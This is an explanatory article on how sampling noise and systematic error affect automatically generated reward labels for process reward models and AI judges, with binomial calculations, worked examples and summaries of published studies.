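# Sampling noise in automatically generated reward labels and its effects on reward models and policies

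## What are automatically generated reward labels, and where does sampling enter?

Developers train language models partly with rewards, which are scores for the text a model writes. Training makes high-scoring text more probable. An automatically generated reward label is a score that a program produces without a human reader. Some of these labels are exact. For example, a program that compares the final answer to an arithmetic problem with the known answer will return the same result every time. Many other labels are estimates. To judge the first half of a solution, a program can have a model finish it several times and calculate the fraction of endings that are correct. That fraction depends on which endings the model happens to generate, and with only two, three or eight endings, it can differ substantially from the long-run rate.

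### Policies, verifiers and reward models

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution over possible next tokens. The same question can therefore produce a different answer on every run. In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy, which is a rule that assigns probabilities to possible outputs. A reward label is a number or class attached to an output, or to one step of it, and used as a training target or a reward.

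The simplest source of labels is a verifier, a program or model that checks whether a final answer is correct. The check depends on the subject. In *Process Supervision for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Monte Carlo Net Information Gain*, Royer, Bhattacharjya and colleagues (2026) used software that recognises equivalent mathematical expressions, ran Python programs against unit tests, and executed database queries to see whether they returned the right result. Each of these checks needs a reference answer or a set of tests, and can run only once the solution is finished.

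Developers train a reward model on a large set of labelled outputs, and it then scores new outputs without a reference answer. An outcome reward model gives one score to a whole solution. A process reward model (PRM) scores each step, so it can show where a solution went wrong, but its training data needs a label for every step.

Rewards have two main uses, best-of-n selection and reinforcement learning. In best-of-n selection, the policy generates n candidate answers, the reward model scores them, and the program keeps the highest-scoring one without changing the policy. In reinforcement learning, an algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters after each batch of outputs to make well-rewarded outputs more likely. One widely used algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of G answers to the same question and reinforces or discourages each according to how its reward compares with the group's average.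 A wrong score can spoil one answer in best-of-n selection, but in reinforcement learning it affects the policy's parameters and can therefore affect later answers.

### The Math-Shepherd recipe

Good step labels used to come from people. PRM800K, the best-known public set, contains about 800,000, and producing such labels takes annotators who can follow competition mathematics. Wang, Li and colleagues (December 2023) replaced the annotators with sampling in *Math-Shepherd*, and their procedure became common. They took the idea from Monte Carlo tree search, which game-playing programs use to value a position by playing on from it. Similarly, they judged a reasoning step by its potential to lead to the correct answer.

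The procedure starts from a problem with a known answer and a solution that some model has written. The program cuts the solution after its first step and gives the problem and this opening to a second model, the completer, which writes the rest through to a final answer. One such continuation is a rollout. The program draws K rollouts, checks each final answer, and turns the K results into a label for the step. Then it cuts after the second step and does the same again, and so on to the end. There are two ways to form the label:

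- **Soft label** = (number of the K rollouts that reach the correct answer) ÷ K
- **Hard label** = 1 if at least one of the K rollouts reaches the correct answer, and 0 otherwise

Both are Monte Carlo labels, meaning they are computed from the outcomes of K sampled rollouts. The soft label estimates p, the probability that a rollout from this point ends at the correct answer. This probability depends on the completer as well as the step, since a stronger completer will reach the correct answer more often from the same partial solution.

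Wang and colleagues applied this to GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and MATH (competition problems). They sampled 15 solutions per problem from each of their generator models, removed duplicates, and labelled every step with K = 8, using a seven-billion-parameter completer. This produced about 170,000 labelled solutions for GSM8K and 270,000 for MATH. They trained their PRM on hard labels, largely for convenience, since a yes-or-no label fits ordinary next-token training, with one reserved token for "has potential" and another for "no potential".

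The PRM helped with both choosing solutions and training models. When a 70-billion-parameter model wrote 256 candidates for each of 500 MATH problems, choosing by PRM score solved 44.5 percent of the problems, compared with 39.4 percent for a majority vote. Each solution's score was the lowest score among its steps. Reinforcement learning with a reward after every step raised Mistral-7B's accuracy from 28.6 to 33.0 percent on MATH and from 77.9 to 84.1 percent on GSM8K. So the labels were informative, and on a sample of 160 steps they agreed with human labels up to 86 percent of the time.

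Later groups used the same method, often with the same number of rollouts. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), who worked on Alibaba's Qwen models, began with roughly 500,000 problems and six to eight solutions for each, and also drew eight rollouts per step.

### One solution, worked by hand

In an invented problem, a printer produces 12 pages a minute for 5 minutes, and 9 of the pages are spoiled. How many good pages are there? The correct answer is 51. A model writes a three-step solution with a subtraction error, and a completer then finishes the solution eight times from each point where it is cut off.

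| Last step before the cut | Rollouts that end at 51 | Soft label | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1: 12 × 5 = 60 pages | 7 of 8 | 0.875 | 1 |
| Step 2: 60 − 9 = 41 good pages | 1 of 8 | 0.125 | 1 |
| Step 3: The answer is 41 | 0 of 8 | 0 | 0 |

Step 1 is correct, and the one rollout that fails from there makes its own arithmetic mistake later. After step 2, seven rollouts keep the wrong figure, while one redoes the subtraction and ends at 51. By step 3 the solution has already stated its answer, so all eight rollouts fail.

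The soft label falls steeply at step 2, where the mistake is. The hard label does not fall until step 3, because a single rollout that repairs the mistake is enough to mark step 2 as good. The hard label for step 2 is therefore a false positive, which is a bad step labelled good. A false negative is a good step labelled bad.

### Sampling error and systematic error

Now suppose the program replaces the eight rollouts from step 2 with eight new ones. If the success probability there is one in eight, the new batch will contain no successes about a third of the time. The hard label then flips from 1 to 0, although the step and the completer haven't changed. The flip comes from sampling error, the difference between a label and its expected value, which is the average label the program would get if it repeated the same procedure endlessly. Sun, Du and colleagues (2025) argue in *An Efficient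 and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* that, whenever this method uses too few rollouts, the count depends partly on chance. For a soft label, the error can in principle be reduced by drawing more rollouts, which brings the fraction closer to p.

Systematic error is the gap between a label's expected value and the quality the label is meant to measure. More rollouts do not reduce it. Sun and colleagues give an example in which the sixth step of a solution contains an obvious mistake, but the completer corrects it and still reaches the correct answer. A thousand rollouts would give a precise estimate of the completer's success rate, but that rate would still be a wrong measure of the step's correctness. Zhang and colleagues point out that a completer can also go from a correct step to an incorrect answer.

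Whether this counts as an error depends on what the label is for. PRM developers usually want to know whether the step is mathematically correct, but they measure how often this completer succeeds from it. That success rate is only a proxy for correctness, however many samples are drawn. If the aim is instead to know how likely this completer is to succeed from the step, the success rate is the right quantity and the only error is sampling error.

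### Other labels that rest on a few samples

The same structure turns up wherever a reward depends on something random that a program can only try out.

**AI judges.** Medical advice and essays have no answer key, so developers often have another language model score each output against a rubric, a written list of criteria. The judge also generates its verdict by sampling, so a second call on the same output can return a different score. *Grad2Reward* (2026) describes the usual set-up, in which the reward for each criterion comes from one sampled True-or-False verdict (K = 1).

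In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model on medical and scientific questions with rewards that combined K = 2 judge scores. The two scores came from different judges, each called once, so their average mixes chance variation with lasting differences between the judges. Calling the same judge more often would not remove those differences. With a single judge and an unchanged rubric, the trained model's score on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, ranged from 0.296 to 0.339 depending on the judge.

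Repeated calls to one judge are a closer match to repeated rollouts. In *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, Lail and Markham (2026) explicitly treat them as Monte Carlo averaging over the noise in each call, though they tested judges on a benchmark and did not train a policy. Developers also use automatic judgements to produce training data for judges. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes spending more computation on verification to label hard proofs, then using those labels to improve the proof verifier.

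**Simulated conversations.** *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) rewarded a reply for how the conversation went afterwards, because a reply that looks helpful now may not help the conversation progress. A second language model played the user and continued the exchange for up to two more turns. The program simulated K = 3 such conversations for each reply and scored them for task success, brevity and engagement.

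In one of their cases, a user asks for a function that splits a text file into tokens, without giving details. One reply guesses the details and writes the code, and another asks about them first. The guess scores higher on immediate helpfulness, but the question scores higher when replies are judged by simulated futures, because in those futures it leads to working code. An AI judge produces the engagement score in this scheme, so one sampled quantity is nested inside another.

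**Task difficulty.** In self-play training, one model (the proposer) invents tasks and another (the solver) attempts them. The proposer should get the highest reward for tasks of useful difficulty, which is measured from the solver's attempts. For tasks that the solver sometimes but not always solves, a common reward is one minus the fraction of attempts that succeed (*CompassPlay*, 2026).

*Explorer-Zero* (Liu, Belli and colleagues, 2026) used K = 8 attempts per task and a difficulty reward that peaks when four succeed. The reward falls by a quarter of its maximum for each success more or fewer than four, so one lucky success can raise the proposer's reward by that much.

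Estimated difficulty can also determine whether a task is used in training. In *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026), again with K = 8, the solver failed all eight attempts on 55.7 percent of the verified tasks, and a filter removed every task with no successes or no failures. Many of the tasks with no successes may have been far too hard, but a task that the solver completes one time in twenty would also usually produce eight failures, and the filter would remove it too.

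### Why K is small

Step labels require K rollouts for every step of every solution. The printer problem took 24 rollouts to produce three labels. Math-Shepherd has about 440,000 solutions, typically with about five steps each, so labeling them with K = 8 takes roughly 18 million rollouts.

Long solutions add to the computation, because a rollout from an early step has to generate almost the whole solution again. Royer and colleagues calculate that the amount of generated text grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. One rollout from each cut adds up to about 45 steps of new text in a ten-step solution and about 190 in a twenty-step solution. By their count, Math-Shepherd-style labelling processed 4.8 billion tokens, against 0.11 billion for their method, which scores a fixed set of already sampled answers after each step and generates no new continuations.

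Sun and colleagues measured how much computation a larger K requires. They searched each of 800 faulty solutions from the beginning for its first wrong step, running 48 rollouts at every step they checked. This took about 210,000 rollouts and 77 million generated tokens, or about 96,000 tokens per solution.

A PRM's developers do this sampling once, when they build the training set, but rewards computed during reinforcement learning require new samples for every new output. In the Explorer-Zero runs of Liu and colleagues, each of the eight attempts could last 30 or 40 turns. A proposer update, which includes those attempts, took about 500 seconds on eight high-end GPUs, while a solver update took about 200 seconds. Wu and colleagues found that running every simulated conversation to its natural end took too much compute, so they stop each one after two turns.

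Wang and colleagues list computing cost as a limitation of their method, but note that it is far below the cost of human annotation. A rollout used to refine the label of one step also can't be used to label a new solution, so for a fixed budget, a larger K means a smaller M, the number of labelled examples.

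## How far off is a label estimated from a few samples?

With eight rollouts per step, a soft label typically differs from the success probability p by 0.1 to 0.2, unless p is close to 0 or 1. This figure comes from the binomial distribution, which describes repeated coin tosses and also gives the chance that a hard label is positive and the chance that two steps are ranked in the wrong order. The same calculations apply to AI judges, but only to the part of their error that varies between calls.

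### The soft label

Count a rollout as 1 if it reaches the correct answer and 0 if it doesn't. Its average value is p. Its variance, the average squared distance from that average, is p(1−p)² + (1−p)p², which simplifies to p(1−p). The variances of independent results add up, so the number of successes in K independent rollouts has mean Kp and variance Kp(1−p). Statisticians call the distribution of this count binomial. The soft label is the count divided by K, which divides the mean by K and the variance by K²:

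- mean of the soft label = p
- variance of the soft label = p(1−p)/K
- standard error = √(p(1−p)/K)

The soft label has mean p, so it is an unbiased estimate of this completer's success rate. Its standard error is the typical distance between the label and p.

| Rollouts per label (K) | Standard error at p = 0.5 | Standard error at p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| 8 | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| 16 | 0.125 | 0.075 |
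| 64 | 0.06 | 0.04 |

Halving the error takes four times as many rollouts, so going from 8 to 64 divides it by only 2.8. The error is largest at p = 0.5. At p = 0.1 it is smaller, but with eight rollouts it is about as large as p itself.

With K = 8, the label can take only nine values. If p is 0.5, the program gets exactly four successes, and so the correct label, in just 27 percent of batches. In 29 percent of batches, the label is off by at least 0.25. Zhang and colleagues call their own eight-rollout estimates "relatively crude".

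Some steps have smaller errors than this. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a public set of 3.17 million steps from solutions to problems with images, with K = 16 and an average soft label of 0.857. The mean of p(1−p) is therefore at most 0.857 × 0.143, so the typical sampling error across the set is at most 0.09, compared with 0.125 if every step had p = 0.5. Most steps in the set have a high success probability and a fairly accurate label, and the largest errors are on steps with p near 0.5.

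Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) prove in *Improving Value-based Process Verifier via Low-Cost Variance Reduction* that the plain average has the lowest variance of any unbiased estimator that uses only the K rollout outcomes. The proof uses Fisher information, a measure of how much a sample can reveal about an unknown quantity. One rollout carries 1/(p(1−p)) of it, so K rollouts carry K/(p(1−p)). No unbiased estimator can have a variance below the reciprocal of that total, p(1−p)/K, which is the variance of the plain average.

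A developer could relax either condition in the theorem. The first option is to accept some bias, for example by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to every count, which pulls all labels towards 0.5. With K = 8, this lowers the typical error from 0.18 to 0.14 at p = 0.5 but doubles it at p = 0.02, because no label can fall below 0.1. The second option is to use information from elsewhere, as Sun, Li and colleagues do with compound Monte Carlo sampling, which reuses the rollouts already drawn from the next step.

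### Putting two steps in order

Suppose one step has p = 0.5 and another has p = 0.6, and the program draws K rollouts from each. The estimates put the steps in the wrong order when the weaker step has more successes. The chance of this is the product of the two binomial probabilities, summed over every such pair of counts. The chance of a tie is the same sum over pairs with equal counts.

| K | Weaker step scores higher | Tie | Better step scores higher |
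|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 25% | 18% | 56% |
| 16 | 23% | 12% | 65% |
| 64 | 11% | 4% | 85% |

With eight rollouts from each step, the better step fails to get the higher label about 44 percent of the time. The program would need about 140 rollouts from each step to reduce that to 5 percent.

Large gaps between steps are much easier to detect. With p = 0.3 and p = 0.8, eight rollouts per step fail to rank the better step first only about 3 percent of the time. In the printer problem, the soft label fell from 0.875 to 0.125 at the subtraction error. If those were the true success probabilities, each label would have a standard error of 0.12 and their difference would have a standard error of 0.17, so the drop is more than four standard errors. Eight rollouts are therefore enough to catch a mistake that ruins most continuations, but far too few to rank reasonable steps against each other.

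### The hard label

A hard label is 0 only when all K rollouts fail. Each one fails with probability 1−p, so they all fail with probability (1−p)^K, and the chance of a positive label is 1−(1−p)^K.

| Success probability (p) | K = 4 | K = 8 | K = 16 | K = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.47 |
| 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.34 | 0.56 | 0.96 |
| 0.1 | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.81 | over 0.99 |
| 0.3 | 0.76 | 0.94 | over 0.99 | over 0.99 |

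These chances are also the average values of the hard label, and they are far from p. At p = 0.1, the soft label averages 0.1 for any K, and more rollouts only narrow the spread around that average. The hard label averages 0.57 with eight rollouts and 0.81 with sixteen. The rule therefore changes the quantity that the label estimates, in addition to any noise it adds.

*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) defines the soft label as the mean of the K outcomes and the hard label as their maximum. As K grows, the mean converges, but the maximum can only stay the same or rise. With enough rollouts, every step from which the completer has any chance of success gets a hard label of 1.

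The hard label acts as an approximate threshold on p. It is equally likely to be 0 or 1 when (1−p)^K = 0.5, which happens at p = 0.083 for K = 8, 0.042 for K = 16 and 0.011 for K = 64, or roughly 0.7/K. Labels change from batch to batch for steps near the threshold but are very stable for steps well above it. At p = 0.5 and K = 8, for example, only one batch in 256 would produce a 0.

A larger K lowers the cut-off, which reduces false negatives on correct steps but increases false positives on mistaken steps that the completer can repair. If the completer succeeds one time in twenty from a correct step in a hard problem, that step gets a false negative label two thirds of the time with eight rollouts and 4 percent of the time with 64. If the completer repairs a mistaken step one time in twenty, the chance of a false positive label rises from 34 percent to 96 percent over the same range. The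 two steps have the same distribution of labels because the completer's success rate is the same from both. In the printer problem, if the completer repairs the subtraction one time in eight, the mistaken step gets a positive label 66 percent of the time with eight rollouts, 88 percent with sixteen, and practically always with 64.

The rule also erases differences among decent steps. At K = 8, the steps with p = 0.5 and p = 0.6 from the ranking example would each get a 1 more than 99 percent of the time.

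A stricter rule might require at least two successes. At K = 8, this cuts the chance of a positive label from 0.34 to 0.06 at p = 0.05, and from 0.57 to 0.19 at p = 0.1. The chance also falls from 0.94 to 0.74 at p = 0.3, so some useful steps now get a 0. Li and colleagues tried stricter thresholds like this with K = 16 and found that the trained PRM got worse.

Sampling noise can shift the average of any reward that isn't linear in the number of successes, including hard labels. The Explorer-Zero difficulty reward peaks at four successes in eight and is meant to favour tasks with p = 0.5. But such a task often gets more or fewer than four successes, so it earns only 73 percent of the maximum reward on average. A larger K would help if the reward depended on the fraction of successes, because that fraction would settle near one half.

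### After zero successes, or one

All of these calculations derive the label from a known p, but a developer has only the label and needs to infer p from it.

The standard error is usually estimated by substituting the observed fraction for p in the formula. After 0 successes in 8, this gives an error of exactly zero, even though eight failures don't prove that success is impossible. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) make this point about benchmarks with few questions in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, and the same arithmetic applies to labels estimated from a few samples. They simulated tests with 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions and known true success rates. The usual 95 percent error bars contained the true rate less than 95 percent of the time, and even with 100 questions the figure was only 92.5 percent.

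One of the alternatives they recommend uses a Beta distribution, a curve over all values of p from 0 to 1 whose height shows how plausible each value is. Before any rollouts the curve is flat, so every value is equally plausible. Each success shifts it towards 1, each failure shifts it towards 0, and it narrows as the rollouts accumulate. After s successes and f failures, it is the Beta distribution with parameters 1+s and 1+f.

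| Successes out of 8 | Average of the curve | Range holding 95% of the probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.00 to 0.34 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.03 to 0.48 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.21 to 0.79 |
| 8 | 0.90 | 0.66 to 1.00 |

After eight failures, p still has a 39 percent probability of being above 0.1 and a 13 percent probability of being above 0.2. The result doesn't depend much on the method. The Wilson interval, which Bowyer and colleagues also recommend, needs no starting curve and runs from 0 to 0.32 for the same eight failures.

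Steps with 0 of 8 and 1 of 8 successes get opposite hard labels, but their curves overlap so much that there is a 24 percent probability that the step with no successes has the higher p. *Don't Pass@k* (2025), another work on evaluating models from few trials, treats a gap between two success rates as real only if their ranges don't overlap. By that strict rule, a step with no successes in eight is distinguishable only from steps with six or more.

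The curve can also show how far to trust a positive label. Li and colleagues call a positive step unreliable if its p is below some threshold, and calculate the probability of this from the number of successes. With a flat starting curve, K = 8 and a threshold of 0.2, the probability that a step is unreliable is 56 percent after one success, 26 percent after two and 9 percent after three, although the hard label is the same in all three cases.

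The flat starting curve is probably not very realistic. In the image-problem data, the average label is 0.857 and 3.57 percent of steps had no success in sixteen rollouts, so a better starting curve might have one hump near 1 and a small one near 0. That would change the percentages, but the count would still hold information that the label drops, since a soft label of 0.5 can come from one success in two rollouts or eight in sixteen. In *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) keep the count and use it to train a PRM to predict a Beta distribution.

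### Repeated calls to an AI judge

A call to an AI judge that returns True or False can be treated like a rollout. If the judge returns True for a given answer with probability g, the average of K independent calls has variance g(1−g)/K, which is at most 1/(4K) (*A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, 2026). The standard error of a single call can therefore be as high as 0.5. With more calls the average approaches g, even if g is the wrong score for that answer.

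Identical calls vary considerably, even at temperature zero. (Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its next token. Zero should in theory give the same output every time, but with commercially hosted models it doesn't.) Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, had GPT-4.1 compare two models' answers to 500 prompts at this setting. Rerunning the same set-up changed the result (win, tie or loss) on 21.2 percent of prompts. The overall score moved by only about one point out of 100, because changes in opposite directions nearly cancelled. This may be tolerable for a leaderboard, which reports overall scores, but training uses the individual results as preference labels.

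Most of the changes happened where the judge's margin was small. Among prompts that were exact ties in one run, 43 percent changed between other runs, compared with about 5 percent at the two widest margins. Noise in the soft label is likewise greatest at p = 0.5 and least near 0 and 1.

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) found a similar concentration when two small OpenAI models compared pairs of answers to 29 questions, with 50 comparisons per question at temperature 1. On average, 13.6 percent of calls disagreed with the majority result. The median question had only 4 to 6 percent disagreement, but 28 percent of questions had more than 20 percent. A majority vote needed 11 calls to match the 50-call majority 95 percent of the time. These numbers are probably higher than they would be in ordinary use, because Yagubyan chose pairs of answers that were close in quality. Yagubyan also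 shuffled the order of the answers between calls, so some of the disagreement comes from the judges' position preferences rather than from sampling.

Numerical scores also vary between samples. In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026), five scores for the same item had an average standard deviation of 0.07 at temperature 0, 0.59 at temperature 0.5, and 1.01 at temperature 1. The average of the five scores ranked the items about equally well at all three temperatures, but the items were easy to rank because they came from three widely separated levels.

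Setting a judge's temperature to zero, which switches off sampling, makes its verdicts more repeatable but not necessarily more accurate. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) had three models check summaries for factual errors and compared the results with human labels. Llama 3.1 scored 59.1 percent in a single run, 61.4 percent with a majority vote over three runs, and 58.4 percent with sampling switched off. The other two models showed the same order. Voting removed some of the noise, while switching off sampling left the judge with one fixed set of verdicts that was no more accurate than a typical sampled set.

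Taking a vote over many calls removes only the variation between those calls. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested judges by showing them each pair of answers in both orders. Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable of the 16 judges they re-ran, with a test-retest score of 0.992 out of 1, but it picked the answer in one particular position about 69 percent of the time. An unbiased judge would do so 50 percent of the time. If a developer called this judge a hundred times with the answers always in the same order, it would return almost the same biased verdict each time.

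In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) compared the size of the two kinds of error. Twelve models each scored 977 Brazilian exam essays three times at temperature 0.7, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Differences between repeated calls accounted for 7.8 percent of the variance in scores, differences in severity between models for 16.7 percent, and the models' particular disagreements about individual essays for 14.3 percent. Lowering the temperature to zero removed 38 to 100 percent of the variation between calls, depending on the model, but changed no model's average score by more than 9 points.

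These variances imply that a single call to a randomly chosen model would typically give a score about 98 points away from the average that such models would give the essay. Averaging eight calls to the same model would reduce this to 89 points, and no number of calls would reduce it below 88. Sunkavalli's summary is that "replication sharpens a biased estimate", since repeated calls don't remove the chosen model's own deviation from the average.

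## Which label errors would more samples fail to remove?

Drawing more rollouts does not remove the systematic error in a soft label. This error arises when the completer repairs a wrong step, guesses the answer, or goes wrong after a correct step.

Measuring this error requires a definition of a correct step. For *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked experts to mark the first step that contained a wrong calculation, an invalid deduction, a misused concept or a missing justification. They stopped at the first error because later steps are hard to judge. If a solution finds x = 2 where x should be 3, the algebra that follows can be valid and still use the wrong number. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) avoids this problem by judging each step together with all the steps before it, so a solution stays wrong once it contains an error. A success probability, by contrast,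 can fall at a mistake and rise again if the solution later corrects it.

### Repairs, guesses and failures

**The completer repairs a wrong step.** In *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, Xie, Xu and colleagues discuss a problem that asks for the sum of the smallest and largest prime factors of 10,101. A solution correctly divides out 3 and 7, but then treats the remaining factor, 481, as prime and gives the answer 484. Since 481 is 13 × 37, the correct answer is 3 + 37 = 40.

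Suppose that a completer, continuing from the false claim that 481 is prime, notices the mistake and corrects it in 40 percent of rollouts. The soft label will settle at 0.4. The hard label will be positive in 98 percent of batches of eight, and almost always with more rollouts. The claim is still false, so more rollouts won't remove the error from either label.

**The completer guesses.** Suppose a question has four answer options, and a wrong step leads the completer to pick one at random. It will be right a quarter of the time, so the soft label settles at 0.25 with more rollouts. The chance of a positive hard label rises from 90 percent with eight rollouts to 99 percent with sixteen.

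Open-ended answers are harder to guess, but a lucky guess becomes more likely with a very large number of attempts. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022) describes a 62-billion-parameter model that attempted problems from MATH up to 256 times each. Overall, about 8 percent of its correct answers came with incomplete or incorrect reasoning. The estimate rose to 30 percent for problems where the majority vote was wrong and only one attempt reached the correct answer. Those attempts started from the question rather than from a partial solution, but a hard label with a large K also relies on isolated successes.

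**The completer fails after a correct step.** *SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) shows a Qwen model's work on an Olympiad problem that asks for all positive integers a, b and c such that a³ + b³ + c³ = (abc)². Only one of the model's eight solutions was correct. It begins by trying a = b = c, which would require a³ = 3, so no integer works. This step is valid but leaves almost all of the problem unsolved.

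If a completer succeeds one time in eight from a correct step, the soft label averages 0.125 for any number of rollouts K. The hard label is 0 in 34 percent of batches of eight rollouts but almost never with 64, so more samples fix that false negative. They can't help when the completer can't produce an idea that the problem needs, because its success probability p is then zero and every label is 0.

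### Math-Shepherd's check against human labels

The 86 percent agreement between Math-Shepherd's labels and human ones came from hard labels at K = 4, with a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model as the completer. Wang and colleagues tried several completers on the same 160 hand-labelled GSM8K steps. The hard labels became less accurate as K increased, which they attributed to false positives, while the soft labels kept getting closer to the human ones.

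The hard-label formula, 1−(1−p)^K, predicts both the rise to a peak and the fall after it. In a hypothetical set, 70 percent of steps are correct and have p = 0.5, and the other 30 percent are wrong and have p = 0.1.

| K | Correct steps with label 1 | Wrong steps with label 0 | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 90% | 62% |
| 4 | 94% | 66% | 85% |
| 8 | over 99% | 43% | 83% |
| 16 | over 99% | 19% | 76% |
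| 64 | over 99% | under 1% | 70% |

By K = 8, hardly any correct steps are still labeled 0, so further rollouts mostly add false positives. Eventually every step gets a 1, and the label accuracy equals the share of steps that are correct.

A soft label doesn't drift like this, because its average stays at p. Let y be the human label, 1 for a correct step and 0 for a wrong one. The average squared distance between the soft label and y is then

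(p − y)² + p(1−p)/K

The first term is systematic error and the second is sampling error. Only the sampling error shrinks as K grows, so the soft label gets closer to the human label, but a gap that depends on p remains. For a correct step with p = 0.5 and K = 8, the systematic term is 0.25 and the sampling term is 0.03. For a correct step with p = 0.9, both are about 0.01. Extra rollouts therefore do little to help measure correctness on steps where the completer often fails, even though these steps have the noisiest labels.

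With only 160 steps, the 86 percent figure has a standard error of nearly 3 points, so a slight fall could be partly chance, although comparing the same steps at every K makes the trend more reliable. The problems were also at grade-school level. In discussing their work's limitations, Wang and colleagues write that annotation quality rises with K, which fits their soft-label results but not the hard labels they used to train their PRM.

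They also found that the labels depended on the completer's size and training. Larger completers produced labels closer to the human ones. When they removed the questions behind the 160 steps from the completer's training data, its labels moved much further from the human ones. The steps were the same, but a completer that had seen the questions was better at finishing the solutions.

### Strong and weak completers

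Ding and colleagues studied this dependence on a larger scale, using the 3,400 solutions in ProcessBench, for which experts had marked the first wrong step. They used four completers with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, two from the Llama family and two from Qwen's mathematics series. Each completer produced eight rollouts per step, and the researchers predicted that the error was at the first step from which all eight failed. They also had each completer attempt every question from scratch sixteen times. They call the success rate on these attempts "self-confidence", although it measures how often the model is right, not how sure it is.

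They distinguish two kinds of mistake:

- **Under-estimation** places the first error too early, or finds one in a correct solution. It was concentrated on questions that the completer rarely solved by itself.
- **Over-estimation** places the first error too late, or misses it altogether. For the more capable Qwen model, it was concentrated on questions that the model usually solved, which is where one would expect it to repair mistakes. For Llama it was spread more evenly.

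Labels were most accurate on questions that the completer usually solved. Even there, when the completer detected an error but misplaced it, it usually placed the error slightly too late. Ding and colleagues conclude that a completer's ability should match the difficulty of the problem. A very strong model may recover from any mistake in an easy problem, and a very weak one may fail at a hard problem from any starting point, so in both cases the labels barely distinguish good steps from bad ones.

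The overall error rates were 56.2 percent with Llama 3.1 8B as the completer and 51.8 percent with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. These rates include more than systematic error. A prediction that is off by a single step counts as an error, and with eight rollouts per step, some of the early predictions must be due to chance. For example, if p is 0.3 at every step of a correct ten-step solution, the chance that all eight rollouts fail is only 6 percent at any given step, but 45 percent for at least one step in the solution. With 64 rollouts per step, they would almost never all fail. More sampling would therefore remove many of the early predictions, but it would make the late ones worse, because each extra rollout is another chance to repair a mistake.

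Xie and colleagues compared hard labels from seven Qwen models with human labels on part of the PRM800K test set. Some of the results are in the table. The F1 score combines precision and recall, so it is low if the labels have many false positives or many false negatives.

| Completer | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.655 | 0.698 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 0.665 | 0.671 |
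| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.610 | 0.521 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 0.631 | 0.549 |

Accuracy ranged from 0.610 to 0.665 across the seven models, and F1 from 0.521 to 0.698. The largest model did worse than a mathematics model with one-twentieth as many parameters. In Math-Shepherd, by contrast, larger completers did better, so size alone does not reliably predict label quality. Xie and colleagues report that the generated labels still differed greatly from the human labels, whatever the model and the number of samples.

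Part of this gap seems to come from repairs. Xie and colleagues used a language model to find rollouts that openly corrected the step, and counted them as failures. Accuracy then rose for all seven completers but never exceeded 0.71, which leaves many errors that visible repairs don't explain.

Xie and colleagues' example of a false negative is less convincing. A solution correctly converts the base-3 number 212 to 23, and a PRM trained on Monte Carlo labels scores this step at only 40.3, compared with 90.8 for the step before. They attribute the low score to failed rollouts. But the solution only had to subtract 23 from 70 and convert the result back to base 3, and a competent completer would rarely fail at that eight times in a row. The low score may come more from what the PRM learned from other examples than from a bad label for this kind of step.

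### Correct answers from flawed reasoning

The verifier counts a rollout as a success if its final answer is correct, even if the reasoning is wrong. To check how often correct answers come with faulty reasoning, Zhang and colleagues sampled eight solutions per problem from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, randomly chose some that had correct answers, and annotated the reasoning by hand. A substantial share contained reasoning errors, and the share was larger for harder problems.

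ProcessBench, from the same team, gives exact figures for solutions by twelve Qwen and Llama models:

| Problem set | Level | Solutions with a correct answer | Of these, with a flawed step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | grade school | 200 | 7 (3.5%) |
| MATH | competition | 500 | 94 (18.8%) |
| OlympiadBench | Olympiad | 500 | 161 (32.2%) |
| Omni-MATH | Olympiad | 500 | 259 (51.8%) |

Zheng and colleagues used annotators with doctoral-level mathematical expertise, who could consult reference solutions. Three annotators examined each solution, and up to two more joined if they disagreed. The team dropped any solution on which no three annotators agreed, about 30 percent of the total, so the percentages leave out many of the solutions that were hardest to judge. All of the generating models produced more flawed reasoning on harder problems, and none was much worse than the rest.

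The percentages also depend on what counts as a flaw, so a strict standard and a lenient one could give quite different rates for the same solutions. Zheng and colleagues included missing justifications, so some of the 259 Omni-MATH solutions may have gaps without containing a false statement. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) also counted missing essential steps, but let annotators ignore minor errors that didn't affect the answer. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) used a language model as the judge, and its prompt listed skipped intermediate steps and random guessing among the flaws.

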